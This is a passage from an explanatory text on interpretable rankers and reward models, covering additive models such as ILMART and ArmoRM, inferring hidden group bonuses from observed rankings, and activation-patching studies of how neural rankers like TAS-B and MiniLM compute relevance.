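Attributions, counterfactuals and stated reasons all need checking because the rankers they describe are too complicated for anyone to read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should avoid this problem in high-stakes decisions by using models that people can understand directly. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2020) apply her argument to ranking in *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*. They note that post hoc explanations can be wrong about what a model does, or give too little detail to show how it works. They think developers have a moral and often a legal duty to let people examine what each feature contributes to decisions about bail, loans or medical treatment.

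### One curve per feature

Zhuang and colleagues build their rankers as generalised additive models, or GAMs. A GAM gives every feature its own curve and adds up the results:

s(x) = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn)

The college's formula is a GAM whose curves are straight lines. For any GAM, the answer to "why A above B?" is exact:

s(A) − s(B) = Σ [ f_i(a_i) − f_i(b_i) ]

Subtraction therefore works for curves as it did for the college's weighted sum. Nobody has to choose a baseline, and a feature with the same value for A and B contributes nothing.

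Unlike a weighted sum, a curve can give a feature more effect over some ranges than others. Suppose a hotel ranker gives 3 points to a hotel 1 km from the centre, 1 point at 5 km and 0.8 points at 9 km. Being 4 km closer is then worth 2 points near the centre but only 0.2 points further out, and anyone can read this off the curve.

Zhuang and colleagues train one small neural network per feature to produce its curve. They then replace each curve with five straight segments, which turns the whole ranker into a printable list of numbers and makes it 17 to 23 times faster. NDCG for the first ten results, multiplied by 100 here and in all the figures that follow, did not fall on Yahoo's data but fell by 0.9 points on Web30K, a set of Microsoft search queries with 136 features per page.

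Information about the query or the user needs different treatment. The time of day is the same for every item in a list, so a curve for it would add the same amount to A and B and cancel out. Zhuang and colleagues instead let such information set the weight w_j of each feature, which makes the difference

s(A) − s(B) = Σ w_j × [ f_j(a_j) − f_j(b_j) ].

A ranker's weights can depend on the context of a search. Distance, for example, might count for more when someone searches for a hotel than when they search for a convention centre. On logs from Google's Chrome Web Store, weights that depended on the user's region, language and path through the site raised NDCG for the first five results from 34.9 to 39.9. The explanation of why A ranks above B stays exact, because both items appear in the same list and share the same weights.

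### What readability costs

A GAM can't represent features that matter only in combination, which makes it less accurate. On Web30K, Zhuang and colleagues' GAM reached an NDCG of 45.1 for the first ten results, compared with 47.3 for an ordinary neural network.

Lucchese, Nardini and colleagues (2022), in *ILMART*, narrowed the gap by allowing a few combinations. They started from LambdaMART, which applies LambdaRank's training to a large collection of decision trees, and restricted what each tree may use:

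1. They train trees that use only one feature each. All the trees for a feature add up to one curve.
2. They let the program add small trees that use two features, until it has chosen about 50 pairs. They keep the list of pairs and throw these trees away.
3. They train new trees that may use only the chosen pairs.

The table shows NDCG for the first ten results on three public datasets.

| Ranker | Web30K | Yahoo | Istella-S |
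|---|---|---|---|
| Neural GAM from Zhuang and colleagues | 45.73 | 75.07 | 69.18 |
| ILMART, single features | 47.05 | 77.21 | 72.36 |
| ILMART, with pairs | 49.55 | 77.57 | 74.04 |

Lucchese and colleagues report a score of close to 52 on Web30K for an unrestricted LambdaMART. Restricting the model to single features therefore lowers the score by about five points, and adding feature pairs recovers half of that. ILMART with pairs also scores 2.2 points higher than the neural network in Zhuang and colleagues' study. These scores come from different studies, but the two studies' figures for the same GAM differ by only 0.6 points, so the readable ranker probably beats that neural network.

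More recent evidence comes from outside ranking. *dnamite* (2025), which presents software for additive models, reports that modern additive models compare well with black boxes on tabular data. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) reports accuracy competitive with the best models, but achieves it by letting the other features influence how much each feature counts. A feature that A and B share could then contribute different amounts to their scores, so the method gives up some of the clarity of a purely additive explanation. Lucchese and colleagues had already found that readable models matched black boxes in classification and regression but lagged in ranking, so these results may not carry over to ranking.

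The readability of these rankers is also debatable. On Web30K, ILMART with pairs consists of 79 curves and 46 charts for pairs of features, so a complete explanation of why it ranks one page above another could have 125 entries. The total is exact, but dividing a pair's entry between its two features would again require something like Shapley's formula. ILMART is still far easier to read than LambdaMART, on which it is based. Zhuang and colleagues point out that good versions of LambdaMART often involve thousands of deep trees, which nobody could follow, though *LURE-RAG* (2026) lists interpretability among LambdaMART's attractions.

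Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, argue that even plain additive models may be less interpretable than they look. For example, when two features nearly always rise and fall together, training can assign their joint effect to either one with almost the same accuracy. The curves then describe the ranker correctly but could easily mislead a reader about what makes a page relevant.

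The features must also make sense to people. When Singh and Anand trained trees to imitate a listwise ranker with an NDCG of 44, the trees reached about 34 with all 132 features, but only about 28 with the 24 that are easy to understand. In web search, requiring simple features may reduce ranking quality more than requiring a simple formula. A college that ranks applicants on three marks doesn't have this problem, because the marks are already easy to understand.

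### Reward models with named qualities

An additive reward model has to produce its own features, because an AI answer doesn't come with a table of them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a model called ArmoRM to give each answer 19 scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, and a small network sets the weights based on the user's prompt, so that safety can count for more when the prompt is likely to lead to a dangerous answer.

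The weights depend only on the prompt, so two answers to the same prompt have the same weights. The difference between their scores is therefore exactly the sum of one term per quality, as in the ranking GAM.

Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so the developers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each. They chose each multiple to remove the correlation on a reference dataset. An answer can therefore lose points under "correctness" for being long. Someone explaining a preference should combine these deductions into a single entry for length, which is easy because each is a simple multiple of the verbosity score.

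ArmoRM shows no overall loss of accuracy. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models choose the better of two answers, it scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model its developers built it on. It did better on difficult chats, safety and reasoning, and slightly worse on ordinary chats. But its developers also trained it on additional ratings and preferences, so the improvement may come more from the data than from the additive structure.

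Such ratings are scarce. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, say this is why reward models with several scores often perform worse than those with one. They train both kinds of output on top of the same network, which improves both. Developers can then rank answers by the single score, by the average of the quality scores, or by a mixture. The quality scores fully explain the ranking only when developers use the average. If they use the single score, the quality scores are just produced alongside it and can rank the answers differently.

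*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) reduces the labelling by choosing which qualities of which answers are most worth rating. A reward model can also be trained without named qualities. In *Beyond Routing Weights* (2026), Wang, Mu and colleagues train one with 20 unnamed scorers, called experts, whose weighted scores add up to the reward. To find out what an expert does, they take the ten pairs of answers where it contributed most to the difference in reward and have a language model describe what the pairs have in common.

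The arithmetic is as exact as ArmoRM's, but the descriptions match the experts only loosely. On new pairs, the correlation between an expert's contribution and how well its description fitted was only 0.36 on one dataset and 0.42 on another. Wang, Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may not correspond to any meaningful quality.

Named scores have a milder version of the same weakness. ArmoRM can show that A won because its correctness score was higher, but that score comes from a neural network with 8 billion parameters. Explaining why the network scored A higher on correctness is as hard as explaining any other reward model's output.

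### Weight and influence

Even a ranker as readable as the college's formula can mislead, since sorting by essay alone gave Pliatsika and colleagues the same four interviews. The applicants' marks show why. For each of the first six, grades and SAT add up to 9, so their scores all equal

3.6 + 0.2 × essay.

Grades and SAT have 80% of the weight, but together they contribute the same amount to all six people's scores, so the essay determines the order, apart from the ties.

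A feature's influence depends on how much it varies among the candidates and on how it varies with the other features. Two marks that rise together reinforce each other. In the table, the essay dominates among the first six because better grades always come with a worse SAT mark, so the two offset each other. Pliatsika and colleagues suggest that the essay could dominate when essay marks are more spread out and grades and SAT marks are highly correlated. The wider spread would increase the essay's relative influence, but the correlation would reduce it.

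A term's influence depends on the pool of applicants, and a readable formula lets anyone who has the marks compute it. One simple measure is the share of the variation in scores that each term accounts for. Over all eight applicants, the shares are 29% for grades, 46% for the SAT and 25% for the essay, which is fairly close to the essay's weight of 20%. Most of the change comes from Osi, who has low marks in everything. The same formula therefore gives the essay modest influence in one group and complete control in another.

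This reply seems right, and the problem hardly arises when explaining why A ranks above B, because two applicants can be compared without the rest of the pool. But the reply relies on having everyone's marks. Eli knows the formula and has one applicant's file, which is enough to calculate a score but not to tell which mark matters most in this year's competition. The college could publish the spread of marks along with the weights.

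Curves have the same problem. When Zhuang and colleagues trained a GAM to predict relevance grades instead of the order, the height of a feature's curve was only weakly related to how much the ranking worsened when they shuffled that feature's values. The two matched much more closely when they trained it on the order, so the training method can affect how misleading a readable ranker is.

It also affects rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer should meet. A judge model scores the answer on each criterion, and developers average the scores. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that labels for each criterion show why one answer beat another, whereas a preference alone doesn't show which criteria either answer met.

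Averaging gives the criteria equal weights, but Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that some criteria still influence the ranking more than others. A judge may score one criterion more decisively than another. Suppose meeting the first criterion typically adds 40 points, while meeting the second or third adds 10 each. An answer that meets only the first then ranks above one that meets only the other two.

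Fan and colleagues split the gap between two answers exactly into three parts: the number of criteria each meets, the unevenness of the judge's scoring, and the remaining noise. For one judge, Mistral-7B, the better answer won 99% of the time when the unevenness favoured it and 86% when it didn't.

Fan and colleagues tried rescaling the scores so that every criterion added the same amount. This lowered the share of groups that the reward put in entirely the right order from 75% to 70%, even though they used the correct labels to do the rescaling. The drop was partly because stretching scores that are close together also stretches their noise. They got better results by capping how much any criterion can add to the gap between items' scores. Giving criteria equal influence therefore doesn't always help, and a developer who can read every criterion's score can at least find out whether it does.

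### Working back from a ranking to a rule

Often the rule is secret, and an outsider sees only the candidates' marks and the final order. In *Explaining Rankings with Hidden Group Bonuses*, Yan, Shetiya and colleagues (2026) try to recover a rule from this information by looking for a weighted sum that reproduces the order, possibly with a bonus for members of groups that the outsider can't see.

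In one example, a university ranks eight applicants by 2 × test + SAT, plus 5 points for those from underprivileged backgrounds. An auditor sees everything in the table except the last two columns.

| Place | Applicant | Test | SAT | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c2 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 0 | 24.0 |
| 2 | c3 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 0 | 23.0 |
| 3 | c1 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 21.6 |
| 4 | c5 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 5 | 20.2 |
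| 5 | c6 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5 | 19.5 |
| 6 | c7 | 5.1 | 8.0 | 0 | 18.2 |
| 7 | c4 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 0 | 18.0 |
| 8 | c8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 17.5 |

Applicant c4 has better marks than c5 in both subjects but ranks lower, and c7 likewise has better marks than c6 in both but ranks lower. If higher marks never lower an applicant's score and the university only adds points, c5 and c6 must have received bonuses.

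Yan and colleagues find the weights using what they call comparison hyperplanes. The hyperplane for two applicants is the set of all weights that would make them tie. With only two marks, it is a single point. For example, c2 and c3 tie when the test has 47% of the total weight, and c2 leads when the test has more. Eight applicants form 28 pairs, so at most 28 points divide the possible weights into intervals. The order without bonuses can't change within an interval, so the auditor needs to try only one set of weights from each. For each resulting order, a program finds the largest group of applicants who are already in the observed order relative to one another. Everyone else needs a bonus, and the best weights are the ones that require the fewest bonuses.

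The number of regions grows quickly with the number of marks. Yan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard when the number of marks is unlimited, so no method is likely to solve every large case quickly. Even with two marks, trying every region finished within half an hour only for up to 5,000 candidates.

They therefore also wrote the problem as a set of inequalities, one for each pair of neighbours in the ranking, and gave it to a commercial solver. With one hidden group, the solver handled 10,000 candidates with 17 marks each in under eight minutes. But the telltale comparisons become rarer when each candidate has more marks. Comparisons in which a candidate was worse in every subject identified about 95% of the bonus recipients with two marks, about 5% with five, and none with eight or more.

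The largest test used the mathematics, physics and chemistry marks of Indian candidates who sat an engineering entrance exam in 2009. Yan and colleagues gave some candidates a hidden bonus and ranked everyone by a weighted sum, so a rule of the right form was certain to exist. For about 300,000 candidates, the solver recovered the bonus and identified everyone who had received it. This shows that the search works on a large scale, but not that real admissions follow such rules.

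### A rule that fits and a rule that someone used

Many rules can produce the same ranking. In the example, c8 would come last with or without the bonus, so the auditor can't tell whether c8 received one. If c5 and c6 received equal bonuses, the test's share of the weight could be from about 63% to 68%. Even an auditor who knew the true weights could tell only that any bonus common to all three applicants was between 3.7 and 5.5 points.

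These differences can change where a new applicant ranks. A ninth applicant with 9.9 on the test and 4.3 on the SAT would come first under the university's formula but second under a rule that gives the test 64% of the weight, even though both reproduce the original ranking equally well. More candidates leave less room for such disagreements, which may be why the solver recovered the bonuses exactly in the large tests.

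An inferred rule therefore can't explain why c5 ranks above c4 the way a readable ranker can. The auditor can say that c5 must have had an advantage beyond the two marks, because every rule of the assumed kind gives it one. But the auditor can only guess the size of the bonus and the reason for it, and would have to supply the label "underprivileged background".

Suppose a university must give everyone in a group the same bonus, and the search finds no weights and bonuses that reproduce its ranking. Yan and colleagues regard this as evidence that the university broke the requirement, but that inference is justified only if the auditor already knows that the university uses a weighted sum of these marks. The ranking might also depend on an interview that the auditor can't see, on more groups than the search included, or on a formula that multiplies marks, as CS Rankings does. If the solver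 runs out of time, the result is inconclusive. The conclusion is strongest when the university has publicly said that it uses this kind of rule, because the failure to find one then contradicts the university's own account.

If the university published the weights and bonuses and gave the auditor the group memberships, the auditor could recompute all eight totals in a minute, without a search. A match would show only that the published formula fits the ranking, since the university could have made the ranking some other way and chosen the formula afterwards to fit it. That becomes hard to believe if the university commits to the formula in advance and the formula then reproduces the ranking of each new year's applicants.

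## Tracing the computation inside neural rankers

A ranker's outputs aren't always enough to determine how it computes them, because two different formulas can respond to the same edit in the same way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, therefore change one part of the computation inside the network and measure how the score changes.

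Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, argue for using causal interventions to study search models. Probing, a popular way to look inside a ranker, trains a small classifier to read some fact, such as how often a query word occurs, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, while an intervention tests whether the ranker uses it.

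### Copying one activation

Most neural rankers are now transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Each layer has several attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Every component adds its output, or activation, to the token's numbers, and later components work from the result.

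Activation patching copies a component's activation from one input to another. Chen and colleagues use pairs of documents that differ in one respect. For the query "average snowfall nyc", both documents begin "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC." One then has an extra "snowfall" at the end, and the other has the filler word "a", which keeps the lengths equal. The method has three steps:

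1. Run the ranker on the document with the extra "snowfall", and store its score and all its activations.
2. Run it on the document with the filler, and record the score.
3. Run it on the filler document again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one from step 1. Let the rest of the computation continue as usual.

The size of the effect is

effect = (patched score − filler score) / (snowfall score − filler score).

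If the two documents scored 100 and 102, for example, and the patched run scored 101.5, the effect would be 0.75. An effect of 0 means copying the activation did not change the score, and 1 means it reproduced the full difference in scores. Repeating step 3 for every component shows which ones carry the information about the extra word.

### Why patching is contrastive

Patching explains one score relative to another, so it always has a fact and a foil. It meets Lipton's condition because copying a component's activation has no effect if the component responds identically to both documents. The patched run resembles the hybrids that Pliatsika and colleagues made by mixing the features of two departments, except that patching does the mixing partway through the computation.

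The effects can depend on the direction of copying, and they are not Shapley values. Suppose the score is x1 × x2, with A = (2, 3) and B = (0, 0). Copying either of A's values into B leaves the score at zero, so neither value has any effect. Copying either of B's zeros into A removes the whole score, so each value has an effect of 1. Chen and colleagues always copy from the document they expect to score higher into the other. This finds components that can raise the score by themselves, but it can miss components that raise it only in combination.

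### Heads that respond to repeated words

Chen and colleagues studied TAS-B, a small search model with six layers of 12 heads each. For about 6,800 queries from MS MARCO, they added a query word to each of the top 100 documents, then kept the 100 queries whose document scores changed most.

Four of the 72 attention heads stood out: 0.9 (head 9 in layer 0), 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8. Copying these heads' activations restored more than the whole difference in score, and disabling them made the ranking much worse. Only the first two draw mainly on other occurrences of the added word. Chen and colleagues suggest that the early heads detect repetition and the later ones use this to build up a signal of relevance. TAS-B encodes documents separately from queries, so these heads can detect only that a document repeats a word, not that the word is in the query.

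The heads had a strong effect on the most relevant tenth of documents for each query and almost none on the least relevant tenth. Chen and colleagues also tried replacing a query word already in the document instead of adding one. No heads stood out in that test, so the four heads may help explain why an extra "snowfall" raises a document's score, but not why removing "snowfall" lowers it.

van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, repeated the experiment and found three of the four heads again, all except 3.8. But when they put the extra word at the start of the document instead of the end, the same three heads had a negative effect on the score. So "these heads count query words" is at best an incomplete description of them.

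The choice of queries may also have made the result look cleaner than it is. *MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a software toolkit for patching rankers and demonstrates it on 1,000 texts sampled by relevance instead of by effect size. In a model that, like TAS-B, reads queries and documents separately, no single head responded strongly to an added query word. In a cross-encoder, which reads the query and document together, several heads responded consistently.

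### BM25 and its parts

The most detailed account of a neural ranker's computation compares it with BM25, which adds up one term for each word t in the query:

score = Σ IDF(t) × TF(t) × (k + 1) / (TF(t) + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length)).

TF (term frequency) is the number of times the word occurs in the document. IDF (inverse document frequency) is higher for words that appear in fewer documents, so "Wellesley" counts for more than "where". The constant k limits the benefit of repeating a word, and b sets how much the formula penalises long documents.

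With k = 0.5 and b = 0.9, for example, a word that occurs once in a document of average length contributes its IDF times 1. Two occurrences raise the multiplier to 1.2 and three to 1.29, but it can never exceed 1.5. In a document twice as long, the multiplier for a single occurrence is only 0.77.

### A semantic version of BM25

*Pathway to Relevance* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) traces the computation in MiniLM, a 12-layer cross-encoder. The model's input starts with a special marker called the summary token, and a small classifier computes the score from that token's final state.

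Lu and colleagues used path patching, which tests whether one component influences another directly. In ordinary patching, a copied activation can affect the score through any later component. In path patching, the program copies the activation of a sender, holds all other components at their original values, and lets only a chosen receiver change. It then puts the receiver's new activation into a fresh run and measures the change in score. They started with the components that directly influence the score and worked backwards to the ones that feed them.

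They used two kinds of document pairs. To "Quebec is a small city in Canada", they added either "Quebec" again, as an exact match for the query word, or the related word "Toronto". The same heads passed both signals to the score, and their effects in the two cases had a correlation of 0.99, though exact matches changed the score more. Lu and colleagues then identified four parts of the computation:

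- Thirteen matching heads in layers 0 to 8 link each query word to identical or similar words in the document. The total attention a query word gives to the document works as a "soft" term frequency.
- Two heads in layers 8 and 9 spread the signal from the rarer query words to the rest of the query. BM25 has no equivalent, because it treats each query word separately.
- The table that gives each word its starting numbers contains something close to IDF.
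- Four heads in layer 10 pass the signals from the query words to the summary token.

The four final heads focus on different query words, depending on how rare the words are. In an earlier version of the paper, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (2025), Lu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between a word's IDF and the attention it gets from head 10.1. Head 10.10 draws mostly on common words.

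To find the IDF, they broke the table of starting numbers down into simpler patterns. The strongest pattern assigns each word one number, which has a correlation of −0.71 with IDF. They then edited this number for a single word. For the query "computer science department number", making "computer" more important raised the score of the document "computer computer computer" more than that of "science science science". Making it less important generally did the opposite.

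Those documents are hardly realistic, but another experiment shows that the edit can change which document ranks higher. Lu and colleagues took 17,537 cases in which adding an offensive word had significantly raised a document's score. When they reduced the word's importance inside the model, the document with the word fell below the one without it in 80% of cases. This counterfactual changes the ranker instead of the text. A large version of the edit lowered the ranker's NDCG by only 1.4%. But a large edit could also damage the word's representation in other ways, so an equally large edit in an unrelated direction would have been a useful comparison.

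The evidence for the matching heads has a similar gap. Replacing their outputs with averages lowered the mean score from 5.1 to −4.4 for documents with the repeated word, and from −2.0 to −4.6 for those with the related word. This shows that MiniLM's scores depend on these heads, but disabling 13 other heads might also have lowered the scores a lot.

The comparison with BM25 is weakest on document length. Lu and colleagues report in their main text that the matching heads pay less attention to a match as a document gains irrelevant sentences, but in an appendix that attention rises while the score falls. Unless the two passages measure different things, the role of these heads in penalising long documents is unclear.

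### Rebuilding the score

If this account is right, a simple formula made from these parts should reproduce MiniLM's scores. Lu and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of three terms for each query token: its IDF-like number, its total attention from the matching heads, and the product of the two. On new query-document pairs from MS MARCO, the sum had a correlation of 0.82 with MiniLM's scores and accounted for about 67% of their variation. BM25 had a correlation of 0.42 and accounted for about 18%.

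They repeated the test on 12 other collections, using the top ten documents that BM25 retrieved for each query. The table gives averages. Rank correlation compares each item's position in two rankings and, like Kendall's tau, ranges from −1 to 1.

| | Reconstruction | BM25 | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with MiniLM's scores | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Rank correlation with MiniLM's order | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
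| NDCG, first ten results | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

Lu and colleagues fitted new weights to the new collections, with a separate set for each query length, so this is a weaker test on unfamiliar data than it sounds. It does show that the same ingredients remain informative.

They also point out that the reconstruction reaches 88% of MiniLM's NDCG of 0.51. But random features reach 69%, and BM25 scores higher than MiniLM itself despite ordering the documents quite differently, so NDCG is a poor measure of fidelity. The rank correlation is more useful. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.66 would mean that the reconstruction misordered roughly one pair in four. For those pairs, it can't explain why MiniLM ranked one document above the other.

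The good fit also doesn't show that MiniLM combines its ingredients the way BM25 does. BM25 multiplies term frequency by IDF, but the fitted formula also includes each of them separately. Removing the product and checking how much the fit worsens would test whether the multiplication matters. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniLM might also use other term-matching formulas, and that they didn't examine its feed-forward parts.

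### Three cross-encoders compared

Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, checked how far such findings generalise. They studied MiniLM and two sizes of MonoBERT, another cross-encoder, on ten collections. MiniLM has 33 million parameters and the larger MonoBERT has 340 million. Patching would have been too expensive on this scale, so they used three cheaper methods:

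- Gradients: they estimated each component's contribution to sigmoid(s(A) − s(B)), where A is a relevant passage and B is not. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B, so the method is contrastive too.
- Information bottleneck: a program learned to block as much attention as possible while preserving the ranker's predictions. The connections that remain are the ones the ranker needs.
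- Ablation: they blocked a route, such as the one from the document to the query, and measured how much the ranking worsened.

The results for the matching heads confirm the earlier work most clearly. Of the ten MiniLM heads that contribute most according to the gradients, eight are on Lu and colleagues' list of 13, compared with about one expected by chance. Both MonoBERT models also have heads that link the query to the document more strongly when the document is relevant. In all three rankers, heads in the early and middle layers tend to match identical words, and later heads match words with related meanings.

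Information about relevance also takes broadly the same route to the score as Lu and colleagues found in MiniLM, gathering in the query tokens before it reaches the summary token. Vast and colleagues found that the query and the document exchange information from the early layers onwards, whereas an older account of MonoBERT held that the model processes them separately at first.

Other findings did not hold across models. MiniLM moves information into the summary token in one to three layers, apparently after refining it in the query and document tokens. The larger MonoBERT takes more layers and refines the information inside the summary token. MiniLM also relies on much the same components across collections, while the MonoBERT models use different components for different collections. An account of MonoBERT based on web searches may therefore be wrong for medical searches.

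Vast and colleagues didn't test whether the MonoBERT models combine their signals the way BM25 does. They cite a probing study of much larger language-model rankers that found traces of some traditional features, such as how many query words a document contains, but not of BM25 scores. That result doesn't rule out a semantic version of BM25, because its scores would differ from the original's.

In later work, the researchers built a cross-encoder that keeps only the routes these experiments had identified as important. It was much faster and ranked documents better on unfamiliar collections, which suggests that the experiments had found something real.

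### Evidence against a document

Vast and colleagues claim that MiniLM may detect signs that a document is irrelevant, rather than signs that it is relevant. Some of its heads link the query and the document more strongly when the document is irrelevant, and these links don't join identical words.

They also blocked all attention in MiniLM except the summary token's attention to itself, which they set to values from 0 to 1. MiniLM scored documents as more relevant at higher values, with a correlation of 0.92. They conclude that MiniLM becomes more confident that a document is relevant when it finds no evidence to the contrary. A version of MiniLM trained on harder examples predicted "relevant" at every value.

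This second experiment is weak evidence. With all other attention blocked, no information from the query or document could reach the summary token, so any other text would have given the same result. The experiment shows what MiniLM predicts without that information, a state that never occurs in normal use. In a related test, Vast and colleagues blocked the other attention but let the summary token's own weight vary. MiniLM then kept about 80% of its ranking performance, because that weight still depended on the hidden words and carried information about them.

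The claim need not conflict with the semantic version of BM25, which adds points for matches. A ranker that starts at 0 and adds a point for each matching word gives the same order as one that starts at 10 and subtracts a point for each missing word. Lu and colleagues' reconstruction can't distinguish between these two rankers, since its weighted sum can start at any value. A's lead over B is the same in both, so the difference matters little when explaining why A ranks above B.

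### When methods disagree

In a short 2025 paper, *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the document to the query in MonoBERT. NDCG fell only from 0.81 to 0.80, so they questioned whether this route was important. The gradients and the bottleneck in the 2026 work suggested that it was important.

Both results could be right. A ranker may normally send information along one route but have another available, so blocking either one alone does little harm. LISTEN, the method from the Dutch news service, has the same weakness when it changes one feature at a time. Testing for a backup route would require blocking several routes together, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

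The smaller MonoBERT is another example. When Vast and colleagues applied its final classifier to the summary token partway through the computation, the predictions were already close to the final ones after about layer 3. Yet blocking all information from reaching the summary token did little damage until the block extended into the last few layers. The early information was apparently present but unnecessary, since the later layers could supply it again. This supports Chen and colleagues' objection to probing.

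Gradients can also be misleading. In MonoBERT, they made the attention that query tokens receive from the markers between the query and the document look important, but the feed-forward parts did little at those markers. Vast and colleagues suggest that attention heads direct attention to the markers when the heads have nothing useful to pass on.

### Two documents in one prompt

Cross-encoders score one document at a time, but a language-model judge often reads two answers together. Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, applied activation patching to this case, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model whether the first document was more relevant to a query than the second. They put the relevant document first in one run, making the correct answer "yes", and swapped the documents in the other, making it "no". They then copied activations from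 the "yes" run into the "no" run to see which ones restored the "yes".

Liu and colleagues studied a question close to "why A above B?", because they compared the model's verdict with the opposite verdict on the same two documents. They found that early layers extract information from the query and documents, middle layers combine it with the instructions, and a few later attention heads produce the answer in the required form. The model used the same components when it judged a single document, and disabling them destroyed its ability to judge relevance or rank documents.

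The shared components could mean that the model assesses each document in much the same way before comparing them. However, they don't prove that it gives each document a fixed score, and the circular preferences of some language-model judges suggest that it might not. The experiment used one relevant and one irrelevant document per query, so a judge choosing between two good answers might rely on different components.

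A model that reads a whole list would be harder to study. Swapping two of 20 passages also changes the context for the other 18, so a patch could carry information about any of them.

### Features inside a reward model

Attention heads are hard to use for explaining a reward model because one head may respond to many unrelated things. Liu and colleagues mention sparse autoencoders as another common tool of mechanistic interpretability. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a learned list of thousands. Researchers name a feature, such as "apology" or "numbered list", by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

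This suits reward models because they typically compute the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the last activation. If f_k is the strength of feature k and v_k is its effect on the score, then

s(A) − s(B) = Σ v_k × [ f_k(A) − f_k(B) ] + remainder.

Features equally strong in both answers cancel out, as they do in ArmoRM's sum of named qualities. Unlike ArmoRM, this method needs no ratings of those qualities and works on an existing reward model.

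The remainder is the part of the lead that the autoencoder does not capture. If it is larger than the lead, the features may favour the losing answer. The features' names can also be wrong, as they often were for the experts in Wang, Mu and colleagues' reward model. A feature in the last layer may mean little more than "good answer", which does not explain why the answer scored well. Patching could then help to find the earlier components that activate the feature.

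### From averages to one pair

Nearly all these results are averages over many documents, but a user asks about two. Testing every head in TAS-B for a single pair takes only 74 runs, so computation is not the main obstacle to explaining one pair. Chen and colleagues' experiment took 720,000 patched runs because it covered 10,000 document pairs and 72 heads. Larger models take longer because they have more components to test and each run is slower.

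The greater difficulty is that two real documents differ in many ways. The seventh token might be "snowfall" in A and "the" in B, so it makes little sense to copy an activation from one document to the same position in the other. Liu and colleagues cut both documents to the same length and copied the activations for all their tokens together. This can identify an important head, but not the words that made it important.

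One solution would be to start from a counterfactual. CREDENCE, for example, can find the fewest sentences whose removal drops A below B. A researcher could replace those sentences with filler of the same length, check that the order still changes, and then patch between the two versions of A to see which components responded to those sentences. The filler might have effects of its own, so it would be sensible to try several kinds.

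Tracing a ranker's computation requires access to the model's activations, which most outsiders who want to examine a commercial ranker do not have. The evidence so far comes from models far smaller than the best language models now used to judge answers. If one of these models writes thousands of words of reasoning before its verdict, researchers would have to trace the computation through all of them.

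## Do the explanations match what the ranker computes?

Most explanations of rankings describe the ranker from outside, without tracing its computation. When researchers say that such an explanation matches the ranker, they may be making any of three claims:

- Reproduction: the explanation gives back the order that the ranker produced.
- Prediction: it correctly tells how the order would change if the items changed.
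- Mechanism: it names the operations that produced the order.

Fidelity tests mostly concern reproduction, while faithfulness concerns mechanism. Evidence for one claim often does little to support the others.

### Rival explanations of one list

A rule can closely reproduce a ranking without matching what the ranker computes, as the college applicants show. Pliatsika and colleagues sorted them by essay alone, ignoring grades and the SAT. If ties are broken in table order, the first five applicants keep their original places and Kat drops from sixth to eighth, behind Leo and Osi. This reverses 2 of the 28 pairs, so Kendall's tau is (26 − 2) / 28, or about 0.86, well above the best average that RankSHAP reached for search results, 0.63.

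Sorting by the SAT alone matches the college's order even more closely, with only Dia and Eli changing places and a tau of 0.93. Breaking ties by the college's own order raises both rules' scores. If tied pairs count as zero instead, both rules score 0.61. With either method, the two explanations fit this list about equally well despite having no feature in common, and their agreement with the list can't show that both leave out most of the formula.

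Prediction is a better test. If 5 is the top mark, there are ten ways a single applicant could gain one point in grades or the SAT. Seven of them would move that applicant up the list, but the explanation "the college ranks by essay" predicts that none would.

Even an explanation that predicted the program's scores perfectly would not establish how the program computes them. The college's program might multiply each of the three marks by its weight and add the results, or it might first average grades and SAT into an academic mark, then compute 0.8 × academic mark + 0.2 × essay. Both programs give every possible applicant the same score, so nobody could tell them apart by editing applications. Someone would have to open the program and change the academic mark directly to see the difference.

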